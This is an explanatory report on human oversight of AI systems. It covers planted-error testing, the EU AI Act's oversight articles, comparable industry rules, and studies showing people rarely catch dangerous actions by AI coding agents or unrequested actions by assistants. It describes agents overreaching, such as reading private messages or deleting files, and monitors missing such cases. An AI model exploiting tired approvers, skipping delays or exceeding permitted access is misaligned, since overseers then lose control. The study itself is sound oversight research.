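Many organisations already have a simpler figure, the share of the AI's outputs that overseers reject or change. Managers may take a low override rate as proof that the AI is good, while critics may take it as proof that nobody is checking. The rate alone cannot settle the matter, because it depends on both the AI and the overseer:

override rate = share of outputs that are wrong × share of those caught + share that are right × share of those wrongly rejected

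Suppose two hospital wards use different AI tools, each of which produces 10,000 outputs (the figures are illustrative):

| | Ward A | Ward B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 100 | 1,000 |
| Wrong outputs overridden | 90 | 90 |
| Right outputs overridden | 10 | 10 |
| Override rate | 1% | 1% |
| Wrong outputs accepted | 10 | 910 |
| Planted errors caught, out of 50 | About 45 | About 4 or 5 |

Two hospital wards can each override 1% of their AI tool's outputs for different reasons. Ward A might have a good tool and attentive staff, while Ward B has a poor tool that hardly anyone checks. A test with 50 planted errors is enough to distinguish them, because staff would catch about 90% of the errors in Ward A and about 9% in Ward B.

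The planted errors also give an estimate of how many real ones there were:

real errors ≈ real errors caught / share of planted errors caught

This gives 90 / 0.9 = 100 in Ward A and 90 / 0.09 = 1,000 in Ward B. The hospital first has to confirm which overrides were correct. The estimate will be too low if the planted errors are easier to spot than the real ones.

When planting errors is too dangerous or too expensive, a second expert can review a random sample of the outputs that overseers accepted. In Ward B, about 9% of these outputs would be wrong, so a sample of 100 would almost certainly expose the problem. In Ward A, the expert would probably find no errors. This method uses real mistakes, but it is slow to detect a small rise in a low error rate.

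A change in the override rate is just as ambiguous. If it falls from 3% to 1% in six months, the provider may have improved the model, or the staff may have stopped reading the outputs. Managers should investigate the change but should not set a target for the rate, because staff who must override at least 3% of outputs can meet the target by rejecting good ones.

### Which updates need a new validation

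Langer and colleagues leave open how often an organisation should repeat its tests after an AI update or a change of staff. NuScale's approval suggests an answer, because its conditions also serve as triggers for further evaluation. The simulator modelled reactors that each produced 50 megawatts of electricity, and NuScale was already planning a 60-megawatt version. NRC staff did not know whether the extra power would create new work for the operators, so they relied on the conditions. If the new version needed an operator to act in a design-basis event, the approval would no longer cover it without further evaluation.

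NuScale's *Human Factors Engineering Staffing and Qualification Results Summary Report* (2022) justifies a crew of three for a design with up to six modules by reusing simulator results from an earlier twelve-module design. NuScale assumes that the operators' tasks will not differ significantly and commits to confirming this in a later analysis. The NRC accepted the design process for the six-module plant while the human factors design was still incomplete. Reusing the results is sensible, provided that NuScale confirms its assumption, because three people should find six modules easier to operate than twelve.

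A team that oversees an AI system can write a similar list when it completes its first validation. The list would state which errors the overseers were able to catch, how much time they had, what their screens showed and how many cases they handled. Each update then needs as much new testing as the assumptions it breaks:

| Change | Test before use |
|---|---|
| New wording in a help page, with the same model and screen | None beyond confirming that nothing else changed |
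| Retrained model that makes the same kinds of error on the original scenarios | No new trial with overseers, but more planted errors in the first weeks |
| Retrained model that makes new kinds of error, or makes them where overseers rarely look | Trials of the affected tasks with overseers |
| New alarm threshold, confidence score or explanation | Trials of the affected tasks, including workload |
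| Fewer overseers, or more cases for each | The busiest scenarios with the new crew size |
| System acts without approval where it used to recommend | Full validation |
| Use on a new group of patients or in a new kind of workplace | Full validation, unless the team can show that the tasks and errors are the same |
| Update that the provider will not describe | Full validation, or no update |

By this standard, the update to the Würzburg bleeding detector would have needed a trial with radiologists because a larger share of its flags were false, even though it missed fewer bleeds. The boundaries in the table are a matter of judgement, since no experiment has established how far a model's errors can shift before overseers need to be tested again. A team may reasonably be stricter where one missed error could kill somebody.

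After a model update, the team also has to revise the planted errors. The old ones resemble the old model's mistakes, so overseers could keep catching them while missing the new model's mistakes.

Conditions can change without a system update, for example when a hospital buys a new scanner or its experienced staff leave. Planting errors regularly can show how these changes affect the overseers. If they missed 5% of errors in the validation and now receive 20 a month, they should miss about one a month. At that rate, they would miss four or more by chance in fewer than 2% of months, so four misses are a good reason to investigate. A smaller decline takes longer to detect. If the miss rate rose to 15%, the overseers would miss four or more in only about one month in three, so the team should also keep a running total over several months.

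## What the law requires of providers and deployers

The EU AI Act will turn some of these decisions about screens, controls and training into legal duties. Article 14 covers how the provider must design a high-risk system for oversight, and Article 26 covers what the deployer must do when using it. For a bleeding detector, the manufacturer is the provider and the hospital is the deployer.

A company becomes a provider, perhaps without meaning to, if it builds an AI agent to sift CVs or puts its own name on another provider's high-risk system, according to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026). The European Commission's draft guidelines, which Data Protection Report quotes, state that human involvement "has no effect" on whether a system is classified as high-risk, so a company cannot avoid that category by adding a human reviewer.

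### Article 14, paragraph by paragraph

Paragraph 1 of the official text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires the provider to design the system, including its interface, so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The Act does not specify how to measure effectiveness.

Under paragraph 2, human oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The provider has to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse as well as the intended use. If nurses are likely to try the insulin system on patients it was not designed for, the provider has to plan for that. Oversight matters particularly for risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on accuracy and data quality, so a provider should not rely on an overseer instead of fixing a known fault.

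Under paragraph 3, the oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider can build a measure into the system where technically feasible, such as a stop button on the insulin pump, or specify one for the deployer to carry out, such as a blood test every two hours. In both cases, the provider must identify the measure before the system goes on the market.

Paragraph 4 lists five things that the provider must enable overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". The middle column of the table below applies them to the insulin system.

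| The overseer must be able to | What this could mean for the nurse | What the Act leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies | Knows that forecasts go wrong when feeding stops, and sees the age of each reading | How soon the nurse must notice a fault |
| Remain aware of automation bias | Has practised with plausible but wrong doses | Whether anyone measures the bias |
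| Interpret the output correctly | Knows how far to trust a forecast | What the screen must show |
| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Can reject a dose and set another by hand | How many doses one nurse may have to review |
| Intervene, or stop the system in a safe state | Can cut off the pump directly | How long stopping may take |

The requirement on automation bias fits the evidence worst, because most of the students in the spacecraft experiment who only received a warning still missed the first failure. A provider might try to meet this requirement by adding a paragraph to the manual, but that would probably change very little.

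Paragraph 5 adds a check for remote biometric identification, such as software that compares faces in camera footage with a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it.

The word "separately" matters a great deal. Suppose each reviewer wrongly confirms 10% of false matches. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will confirm only 1%. If the second reviewer sees the first one's answer and simply copies it half the time, the figure rises to 5.5%:

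0.1 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.055

Two careful reviewers may also make the same mistake about two people who look alike, so the benefit will usually be smaller than expected from the 1% figure.

The two-person rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. A false match in these settings can lead to an arrest or a refusal at the border, so the exception removes the second reviewer where a mistake may do most harm. Under Article 26, police who use such a system to search recorded footage still may not take a decision that harms someone's legal position on the basis of its output alone.

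### What the deployer must do

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The deployer must also follow the provider's instructions and monitor the system. If it has reason to think the system may present a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend use and promptly inform the provider or distributor and the authorities. It must keep the logs under its control for at least six months in most cases, which would give investigators a record of what the overseer received.

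Each of the four requirements for overseers corresponds to a failure described earlier. For example, the helmsman of the USS John S. McCain lacked training, and a nurse who needs a doctor's approval to stop a pump lacks authority. The Act does not define "support", but the term could reasonably include enough time for each case and staff to cover breaks.

*EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, reports that teams often point to an organisational chart as proof of oversight. A chart shows who is assigned to oversight, but examination results and a shift plan would be better evidence that those people can recognise a wrong output and have time to look for one.

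The Act has a separate duty on AI literacy, which legislators weakened in July 2026. Organisations previously had to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy, but now they have to take measures to support it. The amendment did not change the stricter requirement for overseers.

Article 26 also leaves deployers free to organise their own resources when they carry out the provider's oversight measures, which makes responsibility for staffing unclear. Suppose the provider of the insulin system tested it with one nurse for every four patients, and a hospital assigns one nurse to twelve. The hospital can argue that it followed the instructions if they set no limit, and that staffing is its own decision if they do. A provider that knows its system is safe only up to a certain workload should put that limit in both the instructions and the contract.

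### When the duties begin

Neither article applies to high-risk systems yet. In July 2026 the EU postponed them through an amending law, which appeared in the Official Journal of the European Union as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). They will apply from:

- 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment and remote biometric identification
- 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the EU safety laws in Annex I, such as many medical devices

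The reasons for the delay included late technical standards and late preparations by national authorities.

Systems already on the market when these dates arrive are mostly exempt until their design changes significantly. Retraining that the provider planned for in its original assessment may not count as a significant change. A private employer could therefore keep using an old recruitment tool without meeting Article 26. For systems intended for public authorities, providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design hasn't changed. The exemption gives companies a reason to launch early and avoid redesigns, even those that would make oversight easier.

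The amending law also reduces the Act's reach over some products. It moves machinery to a group of products that the Act mostly does not regulate directly, and legislators are to add corresponding requirements to the machinery rules. For other products, including medical devices, the Commission may limit particular requirements where existing product law gives equivalent protection.

### The draft standard

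European standards bodies are writing technical standards for the Act. Once the Commission publishes a reference to such a standard in the Official Journal, a provider that follows it is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. The standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, is still a draft. DIN, the German standards body, published it on 7 August 2026 and took comments until 7 October, according to its *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). Older documents, such as VDE's *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026), refer to it as part of EN 18229-1 because the drafters originally planned to cover logging, transparency and oversight together.

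The draft's table of contents, which DIN has published, is closer to a designer's list of decisions than Article 14 is. It has headings for:

- the time available to react, and cases where a person cannot intervene in real time
- overload and conflict, and reviews of who has been assigned to oversight
- three kinds of measure: later review, intervention after an alert, and continuous monitoring
- testing for automation bias, as well as awareness of it
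- separate functions to disregard, override and reverse an output, and to reach a safe state
- the independence and competence of the people who check biometric matches

The heading on testing for bias is the most promising because it could require providers to measure automation bias, which Article 14 only requires overseers to be aware of. Its value depends largely on whether the standard requires a questionnaire or a trial in which overseers are shown wrong outputs.

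The standard is unlikely to set staffing levels. BSI's *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework* describes it as not specific to any sector and aimed primarily at organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. A standard that covers both recruitment software and insulin pumps probably can't set a single number of cases per overseer, though it could require each provider to state one.

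The standards bodies have also shortened their procedure. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional measure that lets them skip the final vote if the public enquiry has a positive outcome, and deal with comments in the next version. If they do this for prEN 18229-3, critics may have to wait for a second edition to see any changes. In late November 2026 the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, pressed for more openness in how the standards are made (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

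Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* reports that EN 18286, a related standard on how providers manage quality, took legal effect on 14 October 2026. The Commission also plans guidelines on how to apply the high-risk requirements, including Articles 14 and 26.

### The Spanish guidance

Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA (2025), has published a non-binding guide to Article 14 that is more practical than the Act. Its most useful proposal is a "forced error" mode, in which the system deliberately produces some wrong outputs to test whether people notice. The provider builds the mode, and the deployer uses it before launch and in training. In one example, the system proposes an unsuitable insulin dose, and the doctor must identify the mistake and enter the right dose.

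AESIA would allow planted errors only in a test environment, because in live use they could cause real errors. This rule is right unless separate software can reliably block the planted errors, although tests outside live use don't reproduce the pressure of a busy shift.

For high-risk uses, AESIA usually recommends that a person validate every action before it takes effect, even if there are many. It is wary of letting the system act first and having people review the action later, because some harm is hard to reverse. This reasoning is sound for a single large dose of insulin but weaker for a long stream of small decisions. A doctor who has to approve 300 outputs a day and needs two minutes to check each one would spend ten hours checking. The doctor will then approve many of them unread, and the organisation will have a record of validation even though many outputs were never checked.

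The guide also recommends assessed training and a way to deactivate the system immediately. It ends by listing 32 items of documentation, from risk requirements to user manuals. None is specifically a record of how many forced errors the overseers caught, although that would be the most direct evidence that the oversight works.

### Should the law set numbers?

Article 14 describes results that the provider must make possible, but it sets no minimum number of overseers, no limit on their workload and no test they must pass. VDE, a German association for electrical engineering, explains that the provider must verify its oversight measures as part of risk management and include an assessment of them in its technical documentation. The provider chooses the verification method and decides what counts as success.

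There is a good case for this flexibility. The Act covers so many kinds of work that any single staffing ratio would be too strict for some and too lax for others. Fixed numbers also go out of date, as the NRC's older staffing rules did when NuScale proposed one control room for twelve reactors. And a company that has hired the required number of people may stop asking whether they can do the job.

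One objection to the law is that the deployer, not the provider, pays the overseers and so has a reason to hire as few as possible. The law's duties are also vague, which leaves careful companies unsure whether they have done enough, even though fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) argue in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* that bought-in models make this harder. They worked with the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo on a hypothetical recruitment system built on another company's language model. The provider of such a system must comply with the Act but may not get the technical information it needs from the model's developer, and the employer may then struggle to oversee the system. The researchers turn the Act's requirements into a checklist of questions that should help providers find such gaps, but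 they leave testing it empirically to future work.

The objections are more convincing about testing than about numbers. A law can require each organisation to set its own limits and justify them, as 10 CFR 53.730 does by requiring human factors analyses to support a reactor's staffing plan. A provider might have to state the largest workload at which overseers caught enough planted errors, and a deployer that exceeded it would have to run its own trial. A hospital and a recruitment agency would have different limits, but an inspector could check both.

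### Rules that go further

American pipeline rules already work in roughly this way. Controllers watch oil and gas pipelines from control rooms that may be hundreds of miles away. Under 49 CFR 192.631 for gas and 195.446 for hazardous liquids, which the Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration first issued in 2009, the pipeline company must:

- arrange shifts that leave controllers enough time off for eight hours of continuous sleep, and set a maximum number of working hours
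- identify, every month, safety-related data points that have produced false alarms, or whose alarms staff have suppressed
- check, every year, that safety-related alarms have the right limits and descriptions
- monitor, every year, how much activity each controller has to deal with, so that controllers have time to analyse alarms and react
- compare the display with the equipment in the field when it adds or moves equipment

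The company sets its own maximum hours but must write them down and keep records that inspectors can examine. The monthly review would suit AI monitors well, since staff can mute a nuisance flag and forget about it. It could still miss a short lapse like the one in the 2003 blackout, when the analyst at MISO left a trigger switched off for less than four hours.

Medical device rules go further on testing the interface. American manufacturers must validate a device for its intended use, and *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016), from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), explains how to include users in that validation. The manufacturer identifies the critical tasks, those in which a mistake could cause serious harm. People typical of the real users then perform these tasks with the final design in realistic conditions. They should receive the same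 training as real users, with a gap before the test so that they have time to forget some of it. The manufacturer investigates the cause of every serious error or near miss.

The FDA recommends at least 15 participants from each group of users, so nurses and patients who use the same pump would need separate tests. Fifteen people are enough to uncover many design faults but not to prove that errors are rare. If all 15 succeed, the true failure rate could still be as high as 18%, by the formula used for NuScale's crews. The manufacturer also does not control how many patients the hospital assigns to each nurse.

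The AI Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military purposes. US policy on autonomous weapons is in Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, whose 2023 version requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". That phrase is as open as anything in Article 14, and it does not require a person to approve every attack. But the directive also sets firmer requirements. Trained operators must be able to understand the interface readily, see the system's status and follow clear procedures to activate and deactivate it. The system must undergo realistic testing, and again after changes. Senior officials must review most new kinds of autonomous weapon before formal development and again before the armed forces use them.

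The early review is a good model for civilian AI, because officials can reject a design that depends on impossible oversight before anyone has spent much money on it. The directive is weaker in other ways, since it exempts some defensive systems from senior review and lets the Deputy Secretary of Defense waive that review in urgent cases. It is also internal policy, so the department can change the rules for approving its own weapons.

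The four sets of rules assign the main decisions as follows:

| Rules | Staffing | Interface | Testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Deployer | Provider | Provider verifies the oversight measures by a method it chooses |
| US pipeline rules | Pipeline company, which must limit hours and monitor workload | Pipeline company, following an industry standard where practical | Pipeline company, through regular checks of alarms and displays |
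| US medical device rules and guidance | Hospital or other user | Manufacturer | Manufacturer, with representative users |
| US autonomous weapons policy | Armed service that uses the weapon | Department of Defense and its contractors | Department of Defense, before use and after changes |

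## When people cannot oversee the system in time

Article 14 requires providers to make effective oversight possible, but for some systems no interface, staffing or training can achieve that. The system may act faster than a person can respond, produce more output than the available staff can check, or do work that they cannot judge. A design team can test for each of these limits before it decides to rely on a human overseer.

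### Recognising the limits during design

| Limit | The system has reached it if | What might remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | A slow but attentive overseer with a perfect display would still be too late | Slowing the system down or delaying its effects |
| Volume | Outputs per hour × hours for a proper check > people on duty | Fewer and larger decisions, or an automatic filter |
| Judgement | Qualified people with all the evidence and unlimited time still cannot tell wrong outputs from right ones | Independent evidence, such as a measurement |

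The speed test applies the time test from the section on dividing the work under the most favourable assumptions. For example, an AI agent can delete a database in less time than a person needs to read the command. If the overseer first learns of the command when it runs, training them to react faster will not help.

The volume test compares the offered load, defined in the section on staffing, with the number of people on duty. If an agent takes 600 actions an hour and a proper check takes 30 seconds, checking every action would keep five people busy without a break. The team should time careful checks in a trial, because timings from reviewers who already skim would make the workload look manageable.

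The judgement test needs equal numbers of outputs the team knows are right and outputs it knows are wrong. Someone who sorts about half of them correctly is doing no better than guessing, and adding colleagues with the same training won't help. Radiologists looking for bleeds would probably pass, but software developers may not always. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites research in which developers found unfamiliar code from agents hard to review and sometimes took passing automatic tests as evidence that the code was correct.

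Removing one limit on oversight can leave another in place. If the team delays the agent's actions by a day, the overseer has time to respond but must still check 600 actions for every hour the agent worked.

### Green's case against relying on overseers

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green examined 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies on how officials should use algorithms. Some restrict decisions made by an algorithm alone, some direct officials to use their discretion, and the strictest ones require "meaningful" human input. Green argues that hardly any of these requirements are based on evidence that people can meet them.

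A ban on fully automated decisions gives an agency a reason to add someone who approves everything. Giving people discretion over the system's output has not worked well either. Police in London judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct about three times as often as they were. American judges have frequently overruled algorithms that recommended releasing defendants before trial, and have often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score.

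Green's second objection is that requiring an overseer makes a bad system look acceptable. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider a risk score when sentencing, provided the score did not determine the sentence. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that a score that never changes a decision is useless. If the score does change decisions, the court should have asked whether it was accurate and fair enough to do so.

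The overseer can also take the blame for other people's choices. Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man after a false facial recognition match. The companies behind the system and the police chief blamed the investigators. The chief said "it wasn't facial recognition that failed", yet had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The investigators should have checked the match, but senior officers had chosen the system.

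Green would therefore make an agency justify a system in two stages before using it. In the first, the agency explains in writing why an algorithm suits the decision, considering whether the use violates basic rights, how much individual discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. If people will oversee the algorithm, the agency must also show that they can do so, through laboratory experiments with members of the public and then with the staff who would do the job, and plan to monitor them afterwards. In the second stage, the public or an elected body reviews the report and can refuse permission. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already requires its departments to get the city council's approval for surveillance technology.

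Much of Green's evidence concerns predictions about people, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. The overseer in such cases has little independent evidence, unlike a radiologist with a scan, and may not learn for months whether the prediction was right. Green also cites a study of a child welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff overruled many of the tool's errors. The claim that people cannot oversee algorithms is therefore too strong as a general rule. But Green's proposal depends only on oversight failing often enough to justify making an agency prove that its oversight works, and the experiments in earlier sections support that.

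No experiment could settle another part of his argument. If a city should not be tracking its residents with facial recognition, an overseer who removes every false match only makes the tracking more effective.

### The reply: design it and test it

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues take Green's criticism seriously in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), but they consider the evidence mixed because people have caught machines' errors in some studies. They say an effective overseer needs self-control as well as the power, knowledge and fitting intentions described in the first section.

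Self-control includes being able to keep paying attention. If watching a fleet of driverless cars is so dull that a normal person's mind wanders, the overseer fails this condition through no fault of their own. Sterz and colleagues argue that power, knowledge and self-control together are enough to make someone morally responsible. This partly answers Green's worry about blame, because an organisation that withholds any of the three cannot fairly hold the overseer responsible for the result.

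Another design sends people only the uncertain cases. The system produces a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 95%. If the set has one answer, the system uses it, and if it has several, a person chooses among them. On certain tasks, people who chose from such a set were more accurate. The method cuts people's work considerably, but nobody sees the cases in which the system's single answer is wrong.

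Gaube and colleagues also argue that oversight can work if organisations design and resource it properly. They concede that real-time oversight may be infeasible when several agents interact, and such systems may need containment before deployment instead.

Both sides want evidence that oversight works, but they differ more on what should happen without it. Green would keep the system out of use until the evidence exists. For high-risk systems, this is the better default, because untested oversight has often failed.

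### Safety from the machine's own design

A third view is that people should put most of their effort into the system's design and expect little from a last-minute override. Santoro, in *If human oversight fails, how can we build AI systems that don't?*, gives the example of software that sends too many police patrols to minority neighbourhoods. Officers could overrule it one call at a time, but the fault lies in the training data and how the designers defined risk, so the designers should correct both. If officers rely on cues such as unusual driving to decide which van to stop, the designers should build those cues into the model.

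This is good advice for foreseeable faults, but it is weaker for new situations, where an experienced person may notice something that no designer thought to include. For that reason, Santoro still wants managers to watch the results.

Nuclear engineers have taken the idea furthest. Morrow and Hughes Green explain that Part 53, the NRC's new licensing rules, distinguishes two classes of plant by how they bring an accident under control:

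- An interaction-dependent-mitigation facility needs its operators to interact with the plant's systems in some way.
- A self-reliant-mitigation facility can reach a safe outcome through its own capabilities, without operator action.

A developer cannot simply choose the class that requires less human factors work, because the design has to meet operating and technical criteria in the rules.

A nuclear plant can meet such a standard through passive cooling. Just after shutdown, reactor fuel still produces roughly 6% of its full-power heat, but a day later this falls below 1%. If water circulates by natural convection and carries the heat away fast enough, the fuel stays intact without a pump, power supply or operator.

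People at such a plant still supervise it through digital displays, diagnose faults and deal with exceptions, and they can shut it down by hand. They also build, inspect and maintain the passive equipment, so a mistake in maintenance can matter more than one in the control room.

Morrow and Hughes Green warn that highly autonomous plants pose very different problems depending on whether operators may still have to rescue the plant in unforeseen conditions or can only shut it down. Operators who may have to rescue it need to understand what the automation is doing and anticipate its limits. Regulators are still working out how to review such designs. *Human Factors Considerations for Anticipated Uses of Autonomy in Advanced Reactor Technologies*, by Idaho National Laboratory and the NRC, surveys concepts up to fully autonomous operation to find where the NRC may need new guidance.

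No AI model yet has an equivalent of this passive safety. Convection cools the fuel whatever the control software does, whereas a model's refusal to do something dangerous comes from the same network that might make the mistake. Engineers can calculate how much heat the water must remove, but they have no comparable law that limits what a neural network will do with an unfamiliar input. An agent's queued tasks and copied passwords can also remain dangerous after it stops, while a reactor's heat fades after shutdown.

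The nearest equivalents are limits outside the model. A small insulin reservoir limits the size of an overdose, whatever the software commands. A bank account that holds $500 limits what a purchasing agent can lose, and an agent whose login does not permit deletion cannot delete anything with it. The last two are less certain than gravity because they depend on software and correct setup, but they do not depend on the model's judgement.

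### How AI agents push people out

AI agents can reach all three limits at once. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that current agents make their overseers less effective, which they summarise as "oversight degrades the overseer". The user has a task to finish and must also follow the agent's plans, tool choices and reasoning, which arrive faster than anyone can review them. As the agent does more of the work, the user loses the skills needed to judge it.

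They also describe a possible feedback loop. Tired users approve plans that sound confident and are easy to skim. If developers count those approvals as successes when training the next version of the agent, it produces more such plans, and users examine them even less.

Mitchell and colleagues answer three objections. One is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns a page to evaluate, while an agent asks for permission to act partway through a long plan. They agree that better explanations would help but think a tired user will not read them closely. They doubt that better-trained models will make oversight unnecessary, because some of that training relies on the same users' approval.

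This is a position paper. Much of its evidence on lost skills comes from other uses of AI, such as essay writing, and nobody has yet shown the feedback loop in a deployed agent. The evidence that people approve agents' actions without checking them is much stronger.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of its requests to run commands and take other actions. Since most requests are harmless, this figure doesn't show whether users catch the dangerous ones. To test that, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers blocked 13.6% of these commands overall, with the rate falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. A separate AI model that automatically checks each action blocked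 89% of the same commands.

Anthropic has an interest in the result because it sells the agent and wants people to let it run for longer. The testers were also not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose. This might explain a low score, but it less easily explains the fall during the session.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through 18 everyday actions. Seven of these, such as reading private messages, went beyond what the user had asked for.

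| Who decided | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|
| The participant, for every action | 59.6% |
| An AI model, which passed doubtful actions to the participant | 53.9% |
| Rules the participant had set in advance: allow, ask or never | 39.6% |

People did much better here than in Anthropic's test, probably because the unrequested actions were common, the session took about 11 minutes and the screen described each action in plain words. They still approved many of these actions. In the second group, the AI model had passed all seven to the participants, so every failure in that group was a person's decision.

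The result for rules may have been weak because participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions when the assistant asked. The comparison is also less reliable because Yan added participants to this group after the initial random assignment.

Plain wording matters because many real requests do not make clear what the user is approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the request did not show what the action would do. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains.

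Experienced users of AI agents approve actions automatically more often than newer users but also interrupt more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%, according to an Anthropic study republished in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). This may be a sensible use of their attention, but an interruption comes too late if the agent has already deleted something. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) found documented ways to pause or stop 20 of the 30 agents it covers, but users could not easily intervene in five until the agent had finished.

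*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) concludes that if approval is a formality, the agent has more autonomy than the company's policy states. The company should therefore assess the risk as though nobody were approving, unless tests with planted errors show that the approvers catch mistakes.

### Alternatives to real-time oversight

| Alternative | What it does well | Where it fails |
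|---|---|---|
| Limits on permissions | Blocks an action however fast the agent works | The agent can still misuse what it is allowed to do |
| Delay before irreversible actions | Gives people time to respond | Some tasks cannot wait, and somebody still has to check |
| Review by sampling | Keeps the amount of checking manageable | Some harm occurs before anyone notices |
| Not deploying | Prevents all harm from the system | Loses its benefits |

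Permissions should come first, because they reduce the work left for the other methods. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes coding agents that act freely inside a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer, and ask permission only when an action would reach outside it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends always requiring approval for irreversible actions, and checking more closely any actions that affect other people, cost a lot or are new to the agent.

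An automatic check can screen the actions that fixed limits allow. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a check that receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, which might lead it to approve something dangerous. In an early evaluation, the check blocked only 0.4% of ordinary actions but missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone too far. In most of the missed cases, it identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented.

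Adding a person who approves every action may do little to close that gap. In the later test with 1,053 testers, people blocked only six of the 116 dangerous commands that the automatic check allowed. Combining human approval with the automatic check would have raised the share of dangerous commands blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems. That advice is reasonable only if reviewers see few enough requests to read each one properly. Users reject 39% of the agent's plans but only 3% of its requests for individual actions, which suggests people pay more attention to a few large decisions than to many small ones.

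Delaying an action gives people time to review it, but this only works when the action can wait, unlike a car's braking. Suppose an agent deletes 50 files a day and the storage system keeps each one for 24 hours before erasing it. If each file takes two minutes to check, one person can review them all in 100 minutes and restore any that should have stayed. The delay has to be longer than the longest gap between reviews, so 24 hours is too short if nobody works at weekends. The storage system should enforce the delay, because the agent might skip it if it could.

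Sampling suits frequent actions that people can reverse. Suppose an agent issues 2,000 refunds a day and a reviewer checks 100 chosen at random. If 1% of refunds start to go wrong, the chance of finding at least one in a day's sample is:

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%

After three days it is 95%, if the reviewer recognises every mistake. By then the agent has issued about 60 wrong refunds, which the company can probably correct, but 60 wrong insulin doses would be unacceptable. The reviewers also need to see that their findings change something, or they may lose interest, as the statistics tutors did.

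An organisation can also deploy a system with less autonomy than it is capable of. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that developers decide how much autonomy an agent has, and that greater capability does not make greater autonomy inevitable. For example, a company could let an agent prepare payments without giving it access to the bank.

Not deploying a system can also cause harm, since patients may die of bleeds that software would have found. A fair assessment compares the system with how well people do the work now. But safety depends entirely on the model being right if the harm is irreversible, people cannot check in time and nothing outside the model limits the harm. To show with 95% confidence that the model fails less than once in a million actions, the developer would need about three million representative trials without a failure,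 and would have to start again after retraining. An organisation that cannot get such evidence should not deploy the system for that task.
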